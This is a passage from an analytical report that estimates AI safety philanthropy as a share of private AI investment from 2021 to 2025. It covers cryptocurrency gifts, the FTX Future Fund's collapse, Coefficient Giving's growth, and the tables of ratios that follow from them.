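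These totals cover all of the fund's causes. The grants announced for the second half of 2021 add up to $9.6 million, and Tallinn provided 92% of that (arithmetic). Only about $2.3 million, or 24%, went to projects that were plainly about AI, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and AI Safety Camp. The share rises to about two-thirds if it includes groups that worked partly on AI or supported people in the field, such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightcone Infrastructure. Most of the remaining third went to projects that had little to do with AI, including one on feeding people after a global disaster and another on preserving bodies at low temperatures.

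If the AI share was similar throughout 2021, the fund added between $5 million and $13 million to that year's AI safety philanthropy. The largest grant in the late 2021 round was $1.4 million to the Long-Term Future Fund for regranting. A total that includes both funds should exclude this grant to avoid counting the money twice.

### The cryptocurrency gifts

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu cryptocurrency tokens with a nominal value of $665 million. This was far more than all other AI safety philanthropy that year, and equal to 0.46% of the $145.4 billion of private investment in AI.

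The institute received less than this when it sold the tokens. Buterin said in March 2026 that it had raised about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from a cryptocurrency exchange. The sum is approximate, since this is a secondhand report of the donor's estimate, but it is plausible because selling a very large holding of a token usually pushes its price down.

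Buterin said he had expected the institute to sell at most $10 million to $25 million of the tokens. As a share of private investment, the gift was 0.007% to 0.017% at the value he expected, 0.34% at the value he says the institute obtained, and 0.46% at its nominal value.

None of these percentages measures how much AI safety work the gift paid for in 2021, because the institute could keep the money for later years and did not have to spend all of it on AI. According to BingX, Buterin complained that the institute had moved from a broad program on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. Such advocacy can count as AI safety philanthropy, but if the institute's own staff do the work, the cost will not appear in any list of its grants. A full count would have to include both the institute's spending on its own campaigns and what it gave to others, such as the fellowships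 named after Buterin for young researchers working on AI risk.

The gift is much smaller relative to private investment if it is spread over time. If the institute spent $500 million evenly over ten years, all of it on AI safety, the $50 million for 2021 would equal 0.034% of that year's private investment. It probably spent much less in the first year, since small organizations rarely expand so quickly. Later spending also adds less to the ratio, with each $10 million adding 0.007 percentage points in 2021 but only 0.003 in 2025, when private investment was more than twice as high.

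In 2021, MIRI also received cryptocurrency gifts of $4 million from Buterin and $15.6 million from an anonymous donor. Together, these gifts equal 0.013% of private investment and were more than seven times as large as Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to MIRI. Because MIRI does research itself, it makes sense to count the gifts as philanthropy in the year it received them. But MIRI could save the money, so the gifts are not a good guide to what it spent in 2021.

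### The ratios

Stanford HAI's chart gives private investment as $58.18 billion in 2019, $73.79 billion in 2020 and $145.4 billion in 2021. The chart's labels are crowded, so these figures were assigned to years by counting back from the last label, which matches the 2025 total in the text. The label before it is consistent with the growth the text reports for that year.

Corporate investment more than doubled in 2020, from $103.27 billion to $221.87 billion, while private investment rose by 27%. The ratio of philanthropic funding to corporate investment would therefore have fallen by more than half that year even if donors had given the same amount as in 2019. Minority stakes and public offerings made up about $108 billion (calculated) of the 2020 corporate total.

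The table below adds the Open Philanthropy grants listed above to half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total for each year. Halving the fund's total roughly allows for its spending on other causes. The approvals total for 2021 includes the gifts to MIRI, but the spread totals do not. Neither includes the Buterin gift to the Future of Life Institute. All totals and ratios were calculated for this report.

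| Year | Private investment | Grants when approved | Ratio | Grants spread over their terms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $58.18 billion | $62.1 million | 0.107% | $28.6 million | 0.049% |
| 2020 | $73.79 billion | $4.8 million | 0.007% | $16.2 million | 0.022% |
| 2021 | $145.4 billion | $90.0 million | 0.062% | $46.0 million | 0.032% |

The 2020 row is the least reliable because it omits most of that year's grants. Approvals appear to fall sharply partly because of those omissions and partly because all of CSET's first grant is counted in 2019. Ord's range of 0.014% to 0.068% is a safer guide to 2020.

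The comparison between 2019 and 2021 is more informative. Measured by grants approved, the ratio fell by about 42% even though grants increased by 45%, because private investment grew to two and a half times its 2019 level. Missing grants from Open Philanthropy are unlikely to explain the fall. Donors would have had to approve about $155 million in 2021 to keep the ratio at its 2019 level. Some of the roughly $50 million in missing Open Philanthropy grants belongs to 2018 and 2020, but even if all of it belonged to 2021, that year's total would be only about $143 million.

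The fall is less certain when the grants are spread over their terms. Keeping the ratio at 0.049% in 2021 would have required about $71 million, or $25 million more than the table includes. MIRI's use of its cryptocurrency gifts, the Future of Life Institute's spending and smaller grants could together have accounted for much of that difference.

Without CSET, the ratio based on approvals rises from 0.012% in 2019 to 0.030% in 2021, mainly because of the gifts to MIRI and the grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The ratio with grants spread over their terms, also without CSET, falls from 0.030% to 0.010% over the same period, largely because Open Philanthropy's payments to OpenAI ended in 2019.

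Adding the Buterin gift at its nominal value would have a larger effect than all of these differences, raising the 2021 ratio based on approvals from 0.062% to 0.52%. Funding would then appear to collapse the next year even if ordinary grants rose sharply.

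## 2022 and 2023: the FTX Future Fund's collapse and falling investment

AI safety grants probably rose in 2022 and then fell in 2023. Private investment in AI fell in both years, so the ratio of grants to investment was higher than it would otherwise have been. The biggest change among donors was the FTX Future Fund, which launched and collapsed within nine months.

The charitable foundation of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The people who ran it included Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher William MacAskill. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, they said they planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. These sums covered all the fund's causes, including pandemic prevention and AI safety.

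By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them and about $20 million, or 15% of the money. People outside the staff, called "regrantors", directed more than half of the AI money, about $11 million. The fund had given over 100 regrantors budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications and led to 69 awards, with about $5 million for AI. The staff's own picks were worth $73 million, but only one of them, for about $5 million, was in AI.

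The Future Fund continued to make commitments over the summer, and the total had passed $210 million by September 1, according to *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), from the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher. Stephen McAleese used the fund's grants database to count about $32 million for AI safety between February and August, or about 15% of that total. The largest AI grant he lists is $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit. A stricter definition of AI safety might exclude that grant, which would lower his count to about $27 million.

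The New York Times reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. FTX received shares in return, so the money belongs with private investment. Counting the $500 million as philanthropy would add 0.44 percentage points to the 2022 ratio, about 16 times what McAleese's $32 million adds.

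### What the fund paid, and what grantees returned

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned the same day. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarizing a Reuters report, said that some researchers at leading universities never received money the fund had promised them, while others were trying to repay their grants before a court could order them to.

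McAleese's $32 million counts commitments, and he warns that it may be too high if the fund left many of them unpaid. He stopped counting at the start of August because the bankruptcy put grants from the three months before the filing at particular risk. *Future Fund*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the fund made grants worth around $100 million, less than half of the $210 million it had committed. The lower figure may include only money paid, or it may be an older total. If it includes only payments, and 15% of them went to AI, AI safety grantees received about $15 million.

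The FTX estate, which collects money for the exchange's creditors, later recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post on the same forum. That is a third of the $210 million, but it includes donations to all causes from across the FTX group, so it does not show how much AI safety groups returned.

There is little evidence about particular AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* says that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, voluntarily returned $1.25 million, and that the estate investigated $6.5 million that FTX had paid to another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. The wiki's check found that the source cited supported neither claim. If both are true, the two grants equal almost a quarter of McAleese's total, though the investigation does not show that the Center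 for AI Safety returned any money.

Even a confirmed repayment is hard to assign to a year. GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Venture Fund, and passed it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The FTX estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, and the recommended charities kept their grants.

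None of this money was for AI safety, but the same arrangement for AI safety grants would complicate the ratio. The work FTX funded in 2022 would still have taken place, and other donors would have paid to return the money two years later. Subtracting the repayment from the 2022 total would better measure what FTX ultimately donated, while the full total would better measure what grantees had available that year.

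The deadline for the FTX estate to file new claims against grantees passed in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, grantees should be safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had agreed to extend the deadline. Grantees will therefore keep most of the money that the estate had not pursued by then.

The following table compares the total from each of these ways of counting with the $113.01 billion of private investment in AI in 2022. The amounts for the announced plans and for payments assume that 15% of the money went to AI. The last row assumes, only as an illustration, that AI safety groups returned a third of what the fund had promised them.

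| What one counts | Amount for AI safety | Share of 2022 private investment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum announced | $15 million | 0.013% |
| Maximum announced | $152 million | 0.134% |
| Grants made by June | $20 million | 0.018% |
| Commitments from February to August | $32 million | 0.028% |
| Payments, if they were $100 million in total | $15 million | 0.013% |
| Commitments less a third returned | $21 million | 0.019% |

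Excluding the maximum, which was only ever a possibility, these figures differ by at most 0.015 percentage points. Uncertainty about repayments therefore has little effect on the 2022 ratio, although the collapse mattered a great deal to grantees.

### The other funders in 2022

A rough estimate of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants is $74 million. McAleese's text gives no figure for that year, but he counts $336 million since Open Philanthropy's founding, of which about $216 million came before 2022, by Grilo's trend line, and $46 million came in 2023. Grilo's figures are adjusted for inflation, but this makes little difference to the estimate.

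This estimate is probably a ceiling. It assumes that the $336 million total stops at the end of 2023. McAleese usually treats 2023 as the latest full year, which supports that assumption, but he later added data for 2024. Any 2024 grants in the total would reduce what remains for 2022. The estimate could still be too low if Grilo counted policy grants that McAleese left out.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $18 million to all causes in 2022, of which an estimated $9 million went to AI safety. This estimate assumes that AI safety's share of its giving that year equaled the 2019 to 2022 average of 51%. McAleese credits the fund with $53 million for AI safety since 2019, including $30 million in 2023. That leaves $23 million for 2019 to 2022, when it gave roughly $45 million to all causes.

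The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $10 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2023, including $4.3 million in 2023. This leaves less than $6 million for the previous six years, so $2 million is a reasonable guess for 2022.

With the Future Fund's $32 million, the 2022 total comes to about $117 million. A projection McAleese made in July 2023 supports a figure in this range. He expected the major funders to give about 30% less to AI safety that year than in 2022. If that was right and they gave $80 million in 2023, they gave about $115 million in 2022. Other observers thought he had underestimated Open Philanthropy's 2023 giving. If they were right, the drop was smaller than 30%, and the same calculation gives a smaller total for 2022.

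### Grants in 2023

The Future Fund's collapse left more applicants competing for the remaining money. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers who had previously lacked good projects now lacked money. Lightspeed Grants, a new program financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, received about 600 applications for a round of about $5 million. Some of those applications may not have deserved funding, but the Long-Term Future Fund also reported a shortfall of $450,000 a month.

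Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had not run short of money overall. It expected to give $700 million to all causes in 2023, up from $650 million in 2022. But Ajeya Cotra, who worked on its AI grants, said in September that its AI teams did not have enough staff to assess every plausible application. She was then the only grantmaker there who worked mainly on technical AI safety. The fall in its AI grants, from perhaps $74 million to $46 million, may therefore reflect a shortage of staff and the timing of large grants more than a loss of interest.

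McAleese's examples from Open Philanthropy's grants database include $6.9 million for Epoch, which studies trends in AI; $4 million for the Center for AI Safety; and $2.6 million for EleutherAI, a research group. These three grants make up 29% of the $46 million. That total depends on how Open Philanthropy classified each grant, and it may miss AI work filed under broader headings, such as Open Philanthropy's general support for the Future of Life Institute.

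The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 total is harder to reconcile with the fund's own records. The fund gave $21 million in the first half of the year and expected to give another $9 million to $21 million in the second, for a total of $30 million to $42 million across all causes. McAleese's $30 million for AI safety includes about $5 million from the Lightspeed grants, which were separate. The remaining $25 million or so is 60% to 83% of what the fund expected to give.

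This share is higher than in earlier years, when it was about half, but it is plausible because Tallinn had made AI policy work a priority by July 2023. If the share had stayed at half, the fund and Lightspeed together would have given about $20 million to $26 million to AI safety instead of $30 million. The 2023 total for all three funders would then be between $70 million and $76 million instead of about $80 million.

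McAleese's figure of $4.3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund depends on his estimate that two-thirds of its grants concerned AI. If the share was only half, as it was over the fund's whole history, the figure would be $3.3 million, and the total would change very little.

New grantmakers added little funding that can be counted with confidence. Four of the programs that began in 2023, including Lightspeed, planned to give between $8.5 million and $9.7 million in total, but some of that came from donors already counted and some was for other causes. Longview Philanthropy expected to direct more than $10 million, but that also covered other causes and may overlap with grants from other funders. The UK government's new AI taskforce and the grant programs that AI companies announced that year fall outside philanthropy as defined here.

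### Why investment fell

Private investment in AI fell in 2022 for the first time in a decade, by 26.7% according to Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index* (2023). Later editions show a smaller fall because Quid keeps adding companies to its database and revising past years upward.

| Edition of the AI Index | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 edition | $125.36 billion | $91.86 billion | |
| 2024 edition | $132.36 billion | $103.4 billion | $95.99 billion |
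| 2026 edition | $145.4 billion | $113.01 billion | $104.34 billion |

All three editions show investment falling in 2022, and the two later editions show it falling again in 2023. But comparing the 2022 figure from the 2023 edition with the 2023 figure from the 2026 edition would show a rise of almost 14%. The ratios below therefore use Stanford HAI's latest series for both years.

The AI Index does not give a cause for the 2022 fall. Its co-director Ray Perrault told IEEE Spectrum (2023) that private investment in startups had fallen generally that year, but his team had not established whether AI startups did better or worse than others. The general decline is therefore a likely explanation, but may not be the whole one. The same article mislabels the corporate total, $189.6 billion, as private investment. Using that figure would cut the 2022 ratio by about 40%.

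The fall was steeper in large deals than in small ones. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counts 12% fewer investment events in 2022 than in 2021. Deals worth between $100 million and $500 million fell from 277 to 164. Even at $100 million each, the 113 missing deals would account for about a third of the fall in dollars. The largest private deal of 2022 was $2.54 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese electric car maker, so changes in this series may reveal little about companies building advanced AI.

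In 2022, investment fell in both of the largest markets, by 35.5% in the United States and 41.3% in China, according to Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade* (2023). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reports that in 2023 investment rose by 22.1% in the United States and fell by another 44.2% in China. Investment outside the United States fell from about $48 billion to $29 billion (calculated from the same report), a larger drop than the global decline that year.

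OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, too late to affect investment much that year. In 2023, investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion, nearly nine times its 2022 level. In IEEE Spectrum's *15 Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2024* (2024), Nestor Maslej, the editor of the 2024 AI Index, attributed this surge to people responding to systems such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2. Total AI investment still fell in 2023 because investment in other AI companies dropped by about 30%, from roughly $101 billion to $71 billion.

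### The ratios

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $74 million (estimate) | $46 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $9 million (estimate) | $30 million, including Lightspeed |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $2 million (assumed) | $4.3 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | |
| Total | $117 million | $80.3 million |
| Private investment | $113.01 billion | $104.34 billion |
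| Funding ratio | 0.104% | 0.077% |
| Funding ratio without the FTX Future Fund | 0.075% | 0.077% |

These totals mostly count commitments, and the ratios are this report's own calculations. The 2023 ratio is more reliable than the 2022 ratio. The 2023 ratio would be about 0.07% if the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI share had stayed at half, and 0.084% using the smaller investment figure in the 2024 edition. The 2022 ratio depends mainly on the estimate for Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy had given $50 million instead of $74 million, the 2022 ratio including the Future Fund would be 0.082%, slightly above the 2023 ratio.

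On these estimates, grants fell by 31% in 2023, but the ratio of grants to investment fell by only 26% because investment also fell, by almost 8%. The three funders other than the Future Fund gave about 6% less in 2023, yet their ratio rose by about 2% because investment fell more than their grants did. The fall in their grants is well within the error of the 2022 estimate, so these figures illustrate how the ratio can rise when grants fall, but they are weak evidence that the three funders actually gave less.

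The effect is larger over two years. Private investment in 2023 was 28% below its 2021 level, which would have raised the ratio of grants to investment by 39% if grants had stayed the same. The approvals counted earlier for 2021 came to $90 million, or 0.062% of investment. The 2023 total was 11% smaller, but the ratio was 24% higher. If investment had stayed at its 2021 level, the 2023 ratio would have been 0.055%.

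The 2021 total is not quite comparable because it includes $19.6 million in cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI and omits some Open Philanthropy grants. Without the gifts, grants rose by 14% instead of falling by 11%, and the ratio of grants to investment rose by 59%, mostly because investment fell.

Grantees also had income from earlier commitments. If Open Philanthropy paid its multi-year grants in equal installments, CSET, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Percy Liang's group at Stanford together received about $27 million a year in 2022 and 2023 from grants approved in 2019 and 2021. The table excludes these payments, and adding them to its totals would overstate spending because some of the grants approved in 2022 and 2023 also ran for several years. But because of these payments, the money available to grantees probably fell by less in 2023 than new commitments did.

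The ratio of safety grants to private investment in generative AI, the category that includes the companies behind systems like ChatGPT, fell by more than 90% between 2022 and 2023, while the ratio to all private investment in AI fell by about a quarter. Generative AI investment rose ninefold to $25.2 billion in 2023, which implies about $2.8 billion in 2022. The same grants equaled about 4% of generative AI investment in 2022 and 0.32% in 2023. Grants fell by less than a third, so most of the drop in this ratio came from the increase in investment.

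## Since 2024: rapid growth in both grants and investment

Private investment in AI grew by 45% in 2024 and by 127.5% in 2025. The largest AI safety funder also more than doubled its commitments in 2025, so the ratio of its grants to investment changed little between the two years.

That funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 statement *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

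The 2024 total is far larger than the $46 million that McAleese counted for 2023, but some of the difference may come from the methods used. McAleese counted published grants, whereas Coefficient Giving totaled its own commitments, which can include grants that it has not published or has filed under other headings. Without Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2023, readers can't tell how much of the increase is real.

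The $46 million figure also appears in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), where Alexander Berger writes that the technical AI safety team raised its giving from that amount in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Mistaking the team's giving for the organization's whole AI budget would understate the 2024 total by almost three-quarters and put growth in 2025 at 241% instead of 109%. Technical research accounted for $111 million of the $183 million increase. By subtraction, the rest of the AI safety total rose from $122 million to $194 million.

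### Whether the totals include policy grants

Coefficient Giving says its totals cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" (training people and supporting the organizations they work for). The organization does not list policy, although some of its largest AI grants, including those to CSET, have gone to policy work.

The totals probably include at least some policy work. In the same statement, Coefficient Giving cites Epoch AI's $68 million renewal as an example of its growing support for AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, who has long led its AI governance grantmaking, was one of the two people who recommended that grant. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) also uses "safety and security" broadly enough to cover policy research at think tanks such as RAND.

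On the other hand, the description begins with "technical", and governance has its own application process. *Request for Proposals*, a listing for that process, invites projects on law, policy and international coordination, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. Coefficient Giving could easily have left these grants out of a total for technical work. The totals most likely include governance research of the kind Epoch AI does, but it is unclear whether they include policy advocacy. If they exclude advocacy, the true totals for both years are higher.

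The public grants database does not settle the question. For 2025, it lists 226 grants worth about $400 million in the two most relevant funds, which is $49 million more than Coefficient Giving's own total. Policy grants could explain the difference, but one of the funds covers global catastrophic risks in general, so some of its grants may be unrelated to AI. The database may also date some grants to a different year.

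The database also seems to be incomplete. According to Coefficient Giving, the technical team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025. If the database listed all of them, only about 25 of its remaining grants could be for policy, security and training combined, which is implausibly few.

For 2024, counts from the database are lower than $168 million, partly because of how Open Philanthropy categorizes its grants. In October 2024, it gave almost $16 million to Longview Philanthropy under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a search for AI grants would miss that grant. McAleese's January 2025 update also could not include grants that Open Philanthropy had approved but not yet published.

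Coefficient Giving's own totals are therefore better for comparing 2024 with 2025. They may leave out some policy work, but presumably do so in both years.

### The other funders in 2025

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors and also runs its own funds. It directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. The 2025 total includes grants on nuclear weapons and other risks, and some of the money may come from Coefficient Giving or from donors both organizations advise.

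A much safer minimum is the $11.1 million that Longview's fund for advanced AI paid to 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund raised $20 million in that time, so counting donations to the fund instead of its grants would nearly double the figure.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organizations in 2025. Between $28.2 million and $30.6 million of this was for AI, depending on how one counts organizations that also do other work. The midpoint of that range is 86% of the total, whereas AI's share was about half between 2019 and 2022. The fund also makes "speculation grants" before a round ends, and these sometimes exceed what the recommenders later endorse. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports an excess of $0.59 million, which is too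 small to affect the ratio.

Four smaller funders add up to about $53 million:

- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave roughly $30 million. It also makes for-profit investments, which do not count as philanthropy.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to academic research on AI safety. Much of its other AI funding is meant to speed up the technology or put it to good use.
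- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, had raised about $30 million over three years. It has not reported how much it spent each year, so $10 million for 2025 is only an average.
- The Long-Term Future Fund gave perhaps $3 million, but it had not published a report on its payments for a long time.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. Its managers explain in *Closing the LTFF* that they wanted to step back, and that donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money well. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. That is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

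Adding up these funders' totals risks counting some money twice. For example, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, received over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET among its main supporters. The 2025 total already includes the first three, so adding FAR.AI's income to it would count their grants twice. CSET gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, so its support for FAR.AI may come from money already counted in the totals for 2019 or 2021. FAR.AI also got money from the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by an association of AI companies and may not count as philanthropy.

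The table below gives a low and a high count for each funder. For Longview, the low count includes only payments from its AI fund. The low count also excludes the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, because their money may have come from larger funders.

| Funder | Reported or estimated for 2025 | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $351 million | $351 million |
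| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | $11 million | $60 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $28 million | $31 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | $0 | $3 million |
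| Total | | $430 million | $495 million |

The total leaves out the Future of Life Institute, donors who give privately, and several small grant programs, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. But Coefficient Giving's share is so large that adding most of these would change the total only slightly.

### A much higher estimate for 2024

Less is known about the smaller funders in 2024. Longview directed under $30 million that year. If the others, excluding Schmidt Sciences, whose program was new, gave as much as they did in 2025, all funders together gave about $272 million. If the smaller funders gave only half the low estimate of their 2025 giving, the total was about $203 million.

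An October 2025 comparison by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) implies a much larger total. It put philanthropy for reducing climate risk at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million, or 0.30% to 0.50% of private investment in AI.

The difference is too large to be rounding covered by the word "about". If AI safety philanthropy was between $203 million and $272 million, climate philanthropy was 33 to 74 times as large. Even at the low end of the implied range, other donors would have had to give at least another $178 million. Some of this could be private gifts, spending by the Future of Life Institute on its own campaigns, or grants from foundations concerned with the present-day harms of AI. The article does not break down the AI figure,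 so these possibilities cannot be checked.

The year may also be wrong. Twenty times the 2025 total of $430 million to $495 million is $8.6 billion to $9.9 billion, which overlaps the bottom of the climate range. The figure may use a projection for 2025 or include commitments from several years, but it is presented as a 2024 figure.

The itemized total is the better basis for a funding ratio. It fits better with the article's description of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's $168 million would be 62% to 83% of the itemized total, but only 22% to 37% of the total implied by the climate comparison. That comparison was meant to persuade new donors that the field is small, so a rough multiple was enough.

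### The investment surge

Private investment in AI rose from $151.48 billion in 2024 to $344.66 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI's $40 billion round accounts for about a fifth of the increase, but investment would still have doubled without it.

Deals worth more than $1 billion made up half a percent of all deals in 2025 but at least 24% of the money invested. There were 28 of them, up from 15 in 2024. Stanford HAI's timeline of the year lists four: $40 billion for OpenAI, $13 billion for Anthropic, $2.3 billion for Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, and $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers. The 24% figure uses the announced sizes of these four deals and counts the other 24 at $1 billion each, for a total of $81 billion.

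Investors also made many more deals of ordinary size. The number of deals with a known value rose by 56%, from 3,329 to 5,181, and their average value rose by 46%. Either change alone would have increased total investment by about half. The number of deals worth between $100 million and $500 million nearly doubled, from 146 to 286, growing slightly faster than the number worth over $1 billion. The number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71%.

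Investment in American companies rose by 160% to $285.9 billion. This increase made up more than nine-tenths of the worldwide increase. Investment elsewhere grew by about 41%.

Investment in generative AI more than tripled to $170.9 billion, accounting for at least $114 billion of the $193 billion increase. Investment in other AI companies, which had fallen in 2023, also grew, by up to 84%.

Stanford HAI reports that revenue at the leading AI companies was growing at historically fast rates and that their computing costs were rising steeply. Both may have contributed to investors putting in so much more, though Stanford HAI does not say exactly why they did. Fast-growing revenue makes a company attractive to investors, and high computing costs give it a reason to raise more money than it earns. Hyperscalers' own spending on data centers, which this measure excludes, was also increasing.

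### The ratios

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment | $151.48 billion | $344.66 billion |
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving's ratio | 0.111% | 0.102% |
| All funders listed | $203–272 million (estimate) | $430–495 million |
| Ratio for all funders | 0.13–0.18% | 0.12–0.14% |

These ratios are arithmetic from the funders' totals and the 2026 edition of the AI Index.

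The ratio of Coefficient Giving's grants to private AI investment fell by about 8% from 2024 to 2025, because its grants grew by 109% while investment grew by 127.5%. To keep the ratio at its 2024 level, it would have needed to commit $382 million in 2025, $31 million more than it did. That $31 million gap is smaller than the uncertainty about which grants to count. Using the public database's total of $400 million for 2025 would turn the fall into a small rise, but comparing that figure with Coefficient Giving's own total for 2024 would be inconsistent.

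The ratio of Coefficient Giving's grants to private AI investment in 2025 would have been 0.115%, higher than in 2024, without OpenAI's $40 billion round. It would have been 0.091% without Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users. Because a single funding round or grant can shift the ratio this much, it is best described as roughly flat.

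The ratio for all funders probably fell somewhat more, because most smaller funders do not seem to have doubled their giving. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million to AI in 2025, compared with about $25 million in 2023 by McAleese's count. However, the ranges for 2024 and 2025 overlap, and the 2024 range depends on assumptions about what the smaller funders gave.

Using corporate investment as the denominator makes little difference to this comparison. Corporate investment grew by 129.9% in 2025, almost as fast as private investment, and Coefficient Giving's grants fell from 0.066% to 0.060% of it. Using generative AI investment makes more difference, because Coefficient Giving's grants were equal to at least 0.29% of it in 2024 and 0.21% in 2025, a fall of at least 30%.

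### Why funders are giving more

Coefficient Giving began to expand its technical grantmaking in early 2025 because it had come to believe that the main constraint on the research was now a lack of money and skilled people, not a lack of promising approaches, as before. Berger writes in the Coefficient Giving letter that better AI systems had made it easier to test safety methods by experiment. The technical team published a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approval process. It was partly making up for lost time, since Coefficient Giving admits that it had been slow to act on this change.

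Coefficient Giving also came to expect powerful AI sooner. Its September 2026 statement cites rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI systems that write software, and the revenue growth of leading AI companies. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, a grant that takes ten years to produce results may come too late. Coefficient Giving says that its forecasts are uncertain and that most of its grants would be worth making even if the technology took longer.

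Cari Tuna gives another reason in Forbes India's *Change agents*. She argues that investment in AI creates strong competitive pressure to make it more capable, while managing the risks requires companies and countries to coordinate. On this view, growing investment is a reason for more philanthropy.

The AI boom is also making more philanthropy possible. Many employees and early investors in AI companies plan to give away much of their wealth, and public share sales would let them turn it into cash. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets (cited in Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the owners spent a tenth of this each year, their annual giving to all causes would be roughly $40 billion.

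The argument for spending faster because more money is coming depends on the best projects getting funded first. Suppose a field has $100 million of excellent projects and another $100 million of good ones every year, and a new donor will bring $100 million a year starting next year. A funder with $100 million can pay for excellent projects this year. If it waits until next year, the new donor will pay for that year's excellent projects, and the funder's money will go to the good ones.

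Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, makes this argument for global health, where Good Ventures is also spending faster. He adds that organizations need time to hire staff and make plans before they can use much larger grants. Coefficient Giving makes the same point about AI safety. The team behind the Transformative AI Fund, which replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, thinks the field will soon have more money than its organizations can use. The fund is starting with about $1 million and plans to make small grants to new projects. In *Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving also invites people to found large new AI safety organizations.

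The main risk is that the expected money never arrives. Most of it depends on the value of a few AI companies, so a fall in investment could also shrink future donors' wealth. Organizations that had already expanded would then struggle to pay their staff, as some grantees did after FTX went bankrupt. Coefficient Giving acknowledges it does not know how much will come or when.

Existing donors may also have financial interests in the companies whose risks they want to reduce. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India estimated his and Cari Tuna's stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. The couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

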